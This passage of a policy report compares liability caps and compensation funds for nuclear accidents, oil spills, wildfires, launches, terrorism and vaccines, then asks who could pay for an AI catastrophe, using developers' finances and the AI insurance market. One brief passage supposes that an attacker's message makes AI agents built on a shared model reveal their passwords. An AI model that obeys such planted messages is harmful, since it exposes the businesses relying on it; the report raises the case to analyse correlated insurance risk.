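These estimates also compare the cap with a world in which owners must insure against all the damage they could cause. If Congress abolished the cap without requiring that insurance, an owner could still go bankrupt and leave most of a $50 billion loss unpaid. The estimates therefore partly measure the protection that any company gets from having limited assets.

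The effect on safety is even harder to measure. In a Canadian court case over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that it still had choices about safety under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more. He was confident that the cap made an accident more likely, but said nobody could calculate by how much. Heyes thought a government that wanted to support nuclear power should give the industry cash, which would leave its incentive to operate safely intact.

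### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japanese law makes a reactor's operator strictly liable for a nuclear accident, with no cap on the amount. In March 2011, an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors released radiation, and people had to leave areas as far as 30 miles away.

The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts the damages to the public from the Fukushima accident at more than $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure of over $200 billion, apparently because they include the clean-up. Either sum was far more than TEPCO could pay, and its compulsory insurance covered only a tiny part. The government set up a fund that advances TEPCO the money for compensation, which TEPCO and other nuclear companies are supposed to repay over decades. In 2012, the state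 also took a controlling stake in the company. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, estimates that a loan to TEPCO on these easy terms is worth $3.6 billion to $8 billion a year.

Some shareholders sued TEPCO's former executives on the company's behalf for failing to protect the plant against a tsunami. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, then a little under $100 billion. No individual could have paid more than a small fraction of that. In 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, finding that the executives could not have been expected to foresee such a large tsunami.

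Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, but the company could still pay no more than its assets were worth. TEPCO's owners stood to lose their entire investment, whereas an American reactor owner would owe a fixed charge and could keep the rest of its money. That threat was not enough to make TEPCO build adequate defences. Unlimited liability therefore does not guarantee safety, though one disaster is not enough to tell whether a cap would have made the company even less careful.

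Victims of a similar accident in the United States would have a smaller guaranteed fund. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site released radiation, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because owners would pay a separate charge for each damaged reactor. If the damages were $90 billion, Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion.

Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention, a treaty that makes the operator strictly and exclusively liable. Under its current terms, the operator must be liable for at least €700 million. A supplementary treaty adds public money from the country where the plant is, up to a total of €1.2 billion, and contributions from all the member countries bring the total to €1.5 billion. Countries can set higher limits. The United States belongs to a separate convention that would add only about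 $57 million after an American accident.

### Copying the model for AI

Trout, who also proposed the risk fees for AI developers, wants to adapt the nuclear arrangement for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would make the model's developer strictly and exclusively liable, cap the damages, and require the developer to insure against them.

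He argues that a cap needn't weaken the incentive to take care, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose. If the cap is well above the company's assets and the company has to insure up to that level, it will pay for more of the risk than it would under ordinary liability. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their activities. But scaling back is sometimes the right response to a danger that care can't remove.

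Price-Anderson doesn't follow Trout's principle, since it charges each owner far less than many could afford. This departure from the principle matters a great deal for the company with $20 billion of assets and the $100 billion risk. The table shows how much the $400 million precaution would save that company each year if premiums are risk-rated.

| Liability rule | Yearly saving from the precaution |
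|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability, no insurance | $100 million |
| Price-Anderson's current amounts for one reactor | $3.3 million |
| Cap of $100 billion, with insurance for all of it | $500 million |

The company would buy the precaution only under the third rule. Copying the nuclear figures would give it about one-thirtieth of the incentive it would have with no special law.

Trout also expects insurers to do some of the work of regulators. Because there is no accident record, they would have to study how an AI system could cause a disaster and inspect developers closely. They would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, so they could pay for safety research without worrying that rivals would copy it. Compulsory insurance would also help correct for overconfidence. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and its premium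 would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

The nuclear record gives only limited support for this. INPO seems to have made plants safer, but it worked alongside a powerful regulator, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from insurance. The second layer has never paid a claim.

A more serious problem is that there may be too few AI companies to share the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites. If only six companies built the most advanced AI models, each would have to promise $16.7 billion, most of what the company in the example owns, to raise $100 billion. A disaster might also ruin all six at once if their models shared a flaw or customers abandoned the technology.

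The hazard from AI is also less well understood than the hazard from a reactor. Engineers know how radiation escapes from a reactor, and the NRC has built 68 risk models that cover every operating plant. Even so, owners' estimates of the chance that earthquakes, fires and other external events would damage the reactor core varied by several orders of magnitude from plant to plant. Insurers would have much less information about an AI model that its developer replaces within a year. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the criticism that nuclear weapons have physical limits that AI lacks, and answers that its comparison is with power stations. But power stations are physically limited too, because each stays in one place, while copies of an AI model can run anywhere.

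The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse to license a reactor whose owner has no insurance, and it inspects plants whether or not anyone has sued. Heyes pointed out that because the cap removes most of an owner's liability for a major accident, the NRC has to make sure that owners don't neglect safety. No American agency licenses AI models in this way, so a low cap on AI developers' liability would weaken their incentive to be careful, and no regulator would make up for it.

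The original reason for the cap is weaker for AI as well. In 1957, companies said they would not build reactors without a cap, whereas AI developers have built and sold advanced models without one. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering developers a cap in exchange for accepting strict safety documentation. This might appeal to a very rich developer, but a company with $20 billion would gain almost nothing from a $100 billion cap, because bankruptcy already protects it from paying more than it has.

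## Who paid for oil spills, wildfires and other large losses?

No American reactor accident has used up the first layer of nuclear insurance, so the Price-Anderson scheme has never had to cover a catastrophic loss. Oil and electricity companies, however, have had to pay for losses on that scale. A blowout at a BP well in 2010 cost BP and its partners about $67 billion. In California, fires started by power lines bankrupted the state's largest utility in 2019, and another fire may now empty the fund that the state set up to prevent a second bankruptcy.

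### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Under the Act, the company responsible for a ship or well is strictly liable when oil leaks from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the company may have to pay for the clean-up, damage to natural resources, and economic losses such as lost profits. A hotel that loses customers because of an oiled beach can therefore claim its lost profits, which it often couldn't recover under ordinary tort law. The company has a defence only if an act of God, an act of war or certain third parties caused the spill, and its own contractors don't count as third parties.

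In return, the Act caps what the company owes. For an offshore well, the cap applies to damages but not to the clean-up, which the company must pay for in full. The cap was $75 million when BP's well blew out. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) proposed raising it to $133.65 million to catch up with inflation since 1990, and the agency's later rule (2023) set it at $167.8 million. These increases only track consumer prices, so the cap is worth roughly the same in real terms as when Congress set it in 1990.

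A company loses the cap's protection if its gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. Operators in federal waters must also prove in advance that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst spill they could cause.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for urgent clean-up work, and it compensates victims when the company responsible can't pay, has reached its liability cap or is unknown. In nearly half of spills, officials can't identify the source or anyone responsible, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. The fund recovers only about $7 million to $14 million a year from polluters.

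For most of the fund's history, its main source of income has been a tax on each barrel of oil, most recently 9 cents. Refineries pay it on crude oil and importers pay it on petroleum products. Like the charge that reactor owners share, the tax is no lower for a company that takes more care.

Congress has let this tax lapse several times. Without the tax between 1995 and 2005, the fund's balance fell to $485 million in 2006. It recovered to $9.6 billion by 2024. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026. The fund can operate without the tax for now because its interest income has exceeded its payments in recent years. But it can spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one spill.

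### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Four million barrels of oil flowed from the well over 87 days, according to the EPA. BP held the lease with two smaller partners and was in charge of the well.

A legal cap would have limited what BP owed to the clean-up and $75 million in damages, leaving most of the fishermen, hotels and coastal states without compensation from the company. BP announced within weeks of the spill that it would not rely on the cap. It would probably have lost that protection anyway, because the Justice Department later proved at trial that BP's gross negligence had caused the spill. Much of what BP paid was penalties under other laws, which the cap doesn't limit.

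The Clean Water Act sets one of those penalties by the barrel. The maximum was $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. The court found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the sea, not counting oil that BP had captured at the well. Its finding of gross negligence therefore raised the maximum from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion. A per-barrel penalty gives a company a reason to limit the size of a spill as well as to prevent one, provided it has enough money to pay.

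| Part of BP's bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Payments to the five Gulf states | nearly $5 billion |
| Criminal fines | $4 billion |

The first three amounts come from PBS's report on the 2015 civil settlement. The EPA puts the natural resources amount at "up to $8.8 billion". The criminal fines followed BP's guilty plea to 14 felony counts in 2012, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Together the four items make up about a third of the $67 billion, which the Congressional Research Service states in 2018 dollars. The clean-up and claims from people and businesses account for most of the rest. BP says it spent more than $14 billion on the response and clean-up.

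The trust fund's limit for a single spill, then $1 billion, made no difference because BP and its partners could pay. The Congressional Research Service warns that a comparable spill involving other companies could turn out differently. The spill did roughly $57 billion of harm, excluding fines and penalties. If the operator had been a company with $5 billion of assets, it would have run out of money during the clean-up. Even with the $1.5 billion the fund could now add, victims and taxpayers would have had to bear about $50 billion.

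The smaller company would also have had less reason to prevent the blowout. If the chance of a blowout was 1 in 1,000 each year, halving it would prevent about $29 million of expected harm a year but reduce the company's own expected losses by only $2.5 million. Requiring companies to prove they can pay does little to change this, because even the highest requirement, $150 million, is about a quarter of 1% of the harm.

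It is hard to tell how the Act's liability rules have affected safety. Tanker spills became much rarer after 1990, but the Act also phased out single-hulled tankers, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the two measures. The government rewrote the rules for offshore wells after 2010, so a fall in blowouts since then wouldn't show that BP's liability had made other drillers more careful. BP had enough money for liability to matter and was still grossly negligent, but as with TEPCO, one disaster is weak evidence about deterrence.

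### Liability for wildfires in California

California utilities must pay for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if they did nothing wrong. The rule comes from the state constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes or damages private property for public use. Owners who haven't been compensated can sue through a claim called inverse condemnation. Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* (2025) explains that the state's courts have extended this duty to investor-owned utilities. Victims must use ordinary tort claims, such as negligence, for deaths and injuries.

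The courts reasoned that a private utility supplies a public service and can spread the cost of damage among its customers, much as a government spreads it through taxes. But a utility can't raise its prices without permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Utilities were strictly liable to victims but could pass on the cost only if they had taken reasonable care. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because it found that the company had managed its lines imprudently.

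In November 2018 a transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of more than $30 billion from that fire and earlier ones.

PG&E's 2020 bankruptcy plan gave $13.5 billion to a trust for individual victims, $11 billion to insurers that had already compensated their customers, and $1 billion to local governments. The insurers received cash, but the victims' trust received half of its money in PG&E shares, so compensation for people who had lost their homes depended partly on the share price of the company responsible. By 2024 the trust had paid victims about 70% of the amounts it had approved. PG&E's existing shareholders kept their shares, though the issue of new shares reduced their stake in the company.

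PG&E's owners kept something in its bankruptcy even though the fire victims were not paid in full. This departed from the usual account of bankruptcy, in which a company's owners lose everything before its creditors lose anything. It happened partly because the parties had to settle quickly. The state had set a deadline for PG&E to leave bankruptcy if it wanted to join a new fund for future fires.

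### The wildfire fund

California created a wildfire fund in July 2019. A utility pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund reimburses it for the rest. The fund is supposed to reach about $21 billion, with roughly half from the shareholders of the three large utilities and half from a surcharge on their customers. The surcharge raises $902.4 million a year from about 11.5 million customers, an average of $78 each.

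The commission then reviews whether the utility acted prudently. If so, the utility owes the fund nothing. Otherwise, its shareholders must repay some or all of the money, up to a limit based on the value of the utility's network. The limit doesn't apply if the utility had no valid safety certificate from the state or showed conscious disregard for other people's safety.

This arrangement separates what victims receive from what the company pays, as in Polinsky and Che's model of decoupled liability. Victims can recover for property damage without proving carelessness, but carelessness determines how much the shareholders lose. The combination is sensible in principle, but the limit weakens it for the largest fires.

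The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, reported that the fund had received $14.7 billion and paid out $1.13 billion by 30 June 2026. The full $1.13 billion went to PG&E for the Kincade fire of 2019 and the Dixie fire of 2021. PG&E expects the two fires to cost about $3.5 billion in total.

The commission has yet to decide how much of this money PG&E must give back. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026) reports that a proposed ruling would spare PG&E most of the cost and reject consumer groups' claims that the company had been negligent. The commissioners could vote on the proposal as early as December 2026. They have allowed Southern California Edison to pass most of the cost of the 2018 Woolsey fire on to its customers. The limit hardly matters if the commission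 rarely finds a utility imprudent, because shareholders will then seldom have to repay anything.

### After the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire broke out on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed about 9,400 buildings. Los Angeles County investigators found that glowing material had fallen from Edison's transmission towers into dry vegetation (Law360, *Edison Equip. Sparked Eaton Fire, LA County Report Finds*). According to the Los Angeles Times, electricity had arced on a century-old line that Edison had left standing but had not used since 1971.

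Nobody yet knows the total cost. Two firms that model disasters for insurers gave the fund's overseers estimates of $7 billion to $12 billion and $13.7 billion to $22.8 billion. Both estimates cover only insured losses. The table shows who would pay if Edison's claims came to $20 billion. Under the 2019 law, Edison's shareholders could have to repay at most $4.3 billion.

| Who bears the cost | If Edison acted prudently | If it did not, and repays the maximum |
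|---|---|---|
| Edison and its insurance, for the first $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Edison's shareholders, through repayment | nothing | $4.3 billion |
| The fund | $19 billion | $14.7 billion |

Either result would use most of the fund's money, and the administrators have warned that the fire could exhaust it. Edison would still owe victims anything the fund could not cover, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026), fine print in recent state legislation shifts Eaton costs to customers.

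In September 2025, California closed the original fund to new fires and authorised a second account of up to $18 billion. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the law, customers and shareholders will each contribute half. Utilities will pay a combined $300 million a year from 2029, plus a further $3.9 billion if the account looks likely to run out, and customers will pay from 2036 to 2045. In mid-2026 the account was still empty, so a fire in 2027 would probably force the state to borrow against these future payments.

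Even $18 billion may be too little. *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a California Earthquake Authority study ordered by the legislature, estimates that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

Edison has tried to settle claims faster than the courts could. RAND's *Why Quick Compensation Hasn't Replaced Eaton Fire Lawsuits* (2026) found that its direct payment programme made offers an average of 36 days after receiving a substantially complete claim. After two earlier fires, the parties took more than two years just to agree on how to mediate. For a destroyed home, the programme put the average loss at $1.95 million and paid a little over $850,000 after subtracting the owner's available insurance. T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026) reported that the programme had paid more than $625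 million by 30 October 2026.

By October, only about a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building had a claim in Edison's compensation programme, while tens of thousands of people and businesses were suing. RAND suggests several reasons for the low take-up. Edison runs the programme itself, which makes some survivors suspicious. The programme opened almost ten months after the fire, when many had already hired lawyers. It also deducts the full insurance available to an owner, even if the insurer is refusing to pay that much. In October a judge ruled that Edison must face a jury over a central claim in the lawsuits, as Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports, and the first trial is due in January 2027.

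### The fight over the next fire

The state study set out options for changing who pays. One was to end inverse condemnation for fires that utilities cause. Another was to end subrogation, the right of an insurer that has paid a homeowner to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. In the Eaton case, two reported subrogation settlements averaged 55 cents for each dollar insurers had paid. Without subrogation, insurers would recover nothing, and the fund would last longer.

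In August 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom sought to restrict insurers' right to recover wildfire losses from utilities, and insurers warned that premiums could rise (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026, *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires*). Austin (2026), in *Newsom returns to a defining California fight*, described the plan as limiting what utilities must pay victims and their lawyers. The bill failed at the end of the legislative session. Newsom said it was one or two votes short in the state senate and that he was ready to call a special session before his successor takes over in January (KALW, 2026, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*).

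The utilities want a permanent cap on what shareholders pay, even when a company's negligence starts the fire. They argue that wildfire risk has damaged their credit ratings, which makes borrowing more expensive and raises customers' rates. PG&E has postponed $2 billion of investment and blames the failure of the bill. Jamie Court of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog says utilities will have no reason to take safety seriously if customers pay for most of the damage. Caroline Choi, an Edison executive, says a cap wouldn't change the company's focus on preventing fires.

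Both sides are partly right about incentives. Akey and Appel's study of factory pollution suggests that companies take less care when the law protects their owners, which supports Court's argument. But utilities differ from factories because the commission approves much of their safety spending and lets them charge customers for it. Burying a power line may therefore cost shareholders little, so a utility may have reason to do it even if they are liable for only a small part of a fire's damage. The state also requires utilities to file fire prevention plans, so it is hard to tell how much of their recent safety work comes from the fear of paying damages. The credit argument is weaker than it looks because, although a cap may lower interest rates for customers, it does so by moving the cost of large fires from investors to those customers or to victims.

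### Rocket launches

Before a company can launch a rocket under an American licence, it must buy insurance for harm to the public, or show that it can pay for such harm itself, up to the "maximum probable loss". The Federal Aviation Administration calculates this sum for each kind of launch, aiming to set it high enough that the chance of a greater loss is less than 1 in 10 million. The law limits the requirement to $500 million.

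If an accident did more harm than that, the federal government would pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, provided Congress approved the money. The launch company would again be liable for anything above that. A 1972 treaty already makes the United States liable for damage its launches do on the ground in other countries, so the government would carry part of this risk in any case.

Calculating the requirement separately, instead of setting a flat sum, gives companies a reason to choose safer flight paths, because they may then need less insurance and so pay less for it. But an accident with a probability below 1 in 10 million has no effect on the requirement, however severe it would be. The safety record can't show how well this incentive works, because the same agency also refuses licences to launches it considers too dangerous.

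### Terrorism

Insurers paid tens of billions of dollars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Lenders wouldn't finance large buildings without that cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, which don't have to buy it. After a large attack, an insurer would first pay losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of policy. The government would then pay 80% of the rest, until total losses reached $100 billion in a year. Beyond that, neither the insurer nor the government would owe anything more.

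The government charges nothing for this backstop in advance. After an attack, it would recover some or all of its money through a surcharge on business insurance policies. The programme had never paid a claim when it was most recently renewed, in 2019, and that renewal extended it to 31 December 2027.

The Act mostly concerns insurance for the victims' own losses and does not make anyone liable for an attack. Terrorists won't pay damages, and a building's owner can do little to stop them. An insurer could still offer a discount for guards or barriers, but it has less reason to when the government bears most of the largest losses.

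### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine over injuries to their children. Several companies left the market, and Congress feared shortages. In 1986 it created a compensation programme in which injured people claim against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If an injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it.

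The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death. A claimant can reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that claimants can't sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine.

The case for protecting manufacturers is that vaccines also benefit people who never take them. But the protection gives manufacturers less reason to make vaccines safer, and the tax doesn't make up for this because it is no lower for a safer vaccine. Congress relied on regulators to test vaccines before approving them and to monitor them afterwards.

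The PREP Act of 2005 goes further for emergencies. When the health secretary declares one, companies and others who make or supply the listed products are immune from almost all injury claims. The only exception is for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct. The government used this law for Covid-19 vaccines. Injured people can apply to a separate fund, but normally have only a year to apply. The fund depends on money from Congress instead of a tax on doses.

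### The schemes compared

| Risk | Does fault matter? | Cap | Compulsory cover | Shared fund | Government layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil | No, but gross negligence removes the cap | $167.8 million for damages, none for clean-up | $35 million to $150 million | Up to $1.5 billion per spill | None beyond the fund |
| Californian wildfires | Not for property damage, but it affects what shareholders repay | None on claims, but a limit on repayment to the fund | No fixed amount; the utility pays the first $1 billion | About $21 billion, plus up to $18 billion for newer fires | None |
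| Rocket launches | Ordinary tort rules | None | Up to $500 million | None | $1.5 billion in 1989 prices |
| Terrorism | No, insurance pays | $100 billion a year for all insured losses | Insurers must offer it | Surcharge after an attack | 80% above each insurer's share |
| Routine vaccines | No | $250,000 for pain or for death | None | Tax on each dose | Government runs the fund |
| Emergency medical products | Only wilful misconduct | Immunity from other claims | None | None | Payments that Congress funds |
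| Nuclear power | Not after a severe release | About $16.3 billion | $500 million | Charge on every reactor after an accident | Congress may pay more |

Under most of these schemes, victims do not have to prove fault. This suits disasters with thousands of victims and one obvious source, where a trial over carelessness would delay every payment. Industries also find liability without fault easier to accept if it is capped. Reactor owners and vaccine makers could credibly refuse to operate without protection, and insurers did withdraw after 2001. BP, which paid the most, could not bargain in this way after its spill.

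Shared funds recur because a rare, enormous loss can exceed one company's assets and is hard for an insurer to cover. Contributions mostly depend on something easy to count, such as barrels, doses or reactors. Legislators can collect such a levy without arguing about which companies are dangerous, but careful companies get no discount. Schemes that do encourage care usually do so through penalties after the loss. An oil company can lose its liability cap, and a utility may have to repay the fund. These penalties do little to deter a company that is already bankrupt.

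Congress and the states also tended to write these laws just after a disaster or an insurance crisis, with that recent event in mind. California created its wildfire fund after the fires that bankrupted PG&E, and a single fire may now exhaust it. If a spill comparable to Deepwater Horizon happened again, the federal oil spill fund could pay only about one-fortieth of what Deepwater Horizon cost.

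## Who could pay for a catastrophe caused by AI today?

AI has no equivalent of the oil spill fund or the charge that reactor owners share. After a disaster, victims would have to collect from the AI system's developer, the businesses that used the system, and any insurers that covered them. The largest developers now have far more money than the company in the running example, but they have promised much of it to their suppliers, and they can't buy much insurance.

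### What the developers own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. In November, it sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned another $26 billion of private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These sales would bring in about $105 billion, giving Anthropic roughly $237 billion, ignoring fees and whatever else it has earned or spent since June.

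Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion accident out of its own cash. If it carried out the activity in the running example and were strictly liable, it would have good reason to buy the $400 million precaution, which would save it $500 million a year. But it couldn't pay for an accident that killed 100,000 people. At the US government's value of a statistical life, that harm would be $1.42 trillion, about six times what Anthropic has.

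Anthropic also needs the cash to pay for cloud computing. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes puts its cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and Anthropic can't cancel most of them. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers would normally pay much of this bill. If a disaster drove them away, the cloud companies would compete with the victims for Anthropic's cash.

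The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Most of that value depends on future profits, so victims couldn't collect it. Anthropic could try to sell more shares to pay them, but few investors would want shares in a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so outsiders know less about its finances than about a listed company's. In late 2025 it had raised about $60 billion from investors but had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for lawsuits. The company would still bear its own losses, so it would still have an incentive to be careful. But the reserve would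 not add to the money available to victims, and they would have to compete for it with the company's other creditors unless those creditors were barred from claiming it.

### How little insurance is for sale

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The company also says it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies commonly list many risks before they sell shares, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out, so this is a legal warning, not an estimate.

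But people who sell insurance say much the same. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. It would take 2,000 of those policies to cover a $100 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sold it. He has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap, though he was also admitting that his own company couldn't fill it.

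A small policy can still be useful because insurers often test an AI system before covering it. The policy then shows that an outsider has examined the system and accepted some of the risk. But if a $50 million policy has a 1-in-100 chance each year of paying out in full, its expected claims are only $500,000 a year, so the insurer couldn't spend much on studying how a developer's models might cause a disaster.

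The policies also have gaps. Some cover a model only when the customer uses it for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These terms could rule out coverage for the most advanced models, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do.

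Insurance has already failed to cover the full cost of a case far smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly used to train its models. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the whole settlement. Anthropic could easily afford the rest, because the whole settlement was about 1% of its cash and short-term investments.

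### Ordinary policies that don't mention AI

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under ordinary business policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, if a shop's AI system tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her, the shop's general liability policy may well cover the injury, because it covers accidental injuries and doesn't mention AI.

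Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to National Law Review. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. One insurer can make many filings, and a filing doesn't mean that the insurer is using the exclusion. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

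Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. In October 2026 the head of its insurance business, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh will advise its clients to leave insurers that exclude AI. As a broker, Marsh benefits when policies cover more, but its clients do face a real problem. A business without cover has more reason to use AI carefully if it has enough money to lose. If it has very little, the exclusion mostly harms the business's victims.

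### Why the claims could all arrive at once

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, aicentral reports. Insurers are much more worried about a failure in a model that thousands of companies use. Many businesses build their products on the same few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a hacker finds a message that makes one company's AI agent reveal its passwords, the same message may work on other companies' agents built on that model.

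Suppose 20,000 businesses rely on one model, and a single flaw in it exposes each of them to $5 million of claims. The claims total $100 billion. If each business has an ordinary $2 million liability policy that covers them, insurers owe $40 billion, for which they have mostly charged no premium. If the policies exclude AI, insurers owe nothing, and victims have to collect from the 20,000 businesses or the developer.

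Insurers would find it hard to limit this exposure, because a silent policy gives them no reason to ask which model a customer uses. The claims could also fall on several kinds of insurance at once. For example, a flaw that stops a hospital's equipment could lead to claims for injuries, lost income and poor management. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses could build up across different kinds of policy.

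Changing to a newer model might not remove the flaw. Anthropic uses its existing models to help build new ones, and it warns in its S-1 that the older models could pass on errors that are hard to detect.

Contracts may shift much of the loss from customers to the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. If 20,000 customers had such an indemnity and it covered claims from a catastrophe, a single flaw could leave Anthropic owing money to all of them.

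### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance startup, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. It thinks wider losses could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover, businesses used less AI and investors sold their shares, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write AIUC's report, but some people in the insurance industry call such warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new products. Courts would probably not make the developer pay for most of the wider losses, because they are purely economic.

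The table follows $100 billion of direct damage through a developer's insurance and cash. It rests on several assumptions:

- The developer is liable for all of the harm and has $500 million of insurance, the top of Kalinich's range.
- Ordinary policies exclude AI and pay nothing.
- In the first three rows, the developer has Anthropic's $237 billion in cash and $450 billion of cloud agreements.
- If it fails, victims and cloud companies share the cash in proportion to their claims, and nobody else claims any of it.

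| What happens to the developer | Insurers pay | Developer pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in business | $0.5 billion | $99.5 billion | nothing |
| It fails, and cloud companies claim $225 billion | $0.5 billion | $72.7 billion | $26.8 billion |
| It fails, and cloud companies claim $450 billion | $0.5 billion | $42.9 billion | $56.6 billion |
| It had only $20 billion, and no other creditors | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

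The third row is probably too pessimistic, because the cloud companies could rent their computers to someone else and would then have smaller losses to claim. The first row may be too optimistic, because lawsuits over a disaster take years and the developer might have spent the cash before they ended.

The developer's incentive to prevent an accident is stronger than the victims' losses suggest. An accident that ruined Anthropic would cost it all $237 billion, whether the money went to victims or to cloud companies. Halving a 1-in-100 yearly chance of that would save it almost $1.2 billion a year on average, well above the cost of the precaution. But like any company facing ruin, it would have little financial reason to limit the size of the disaster.

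### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

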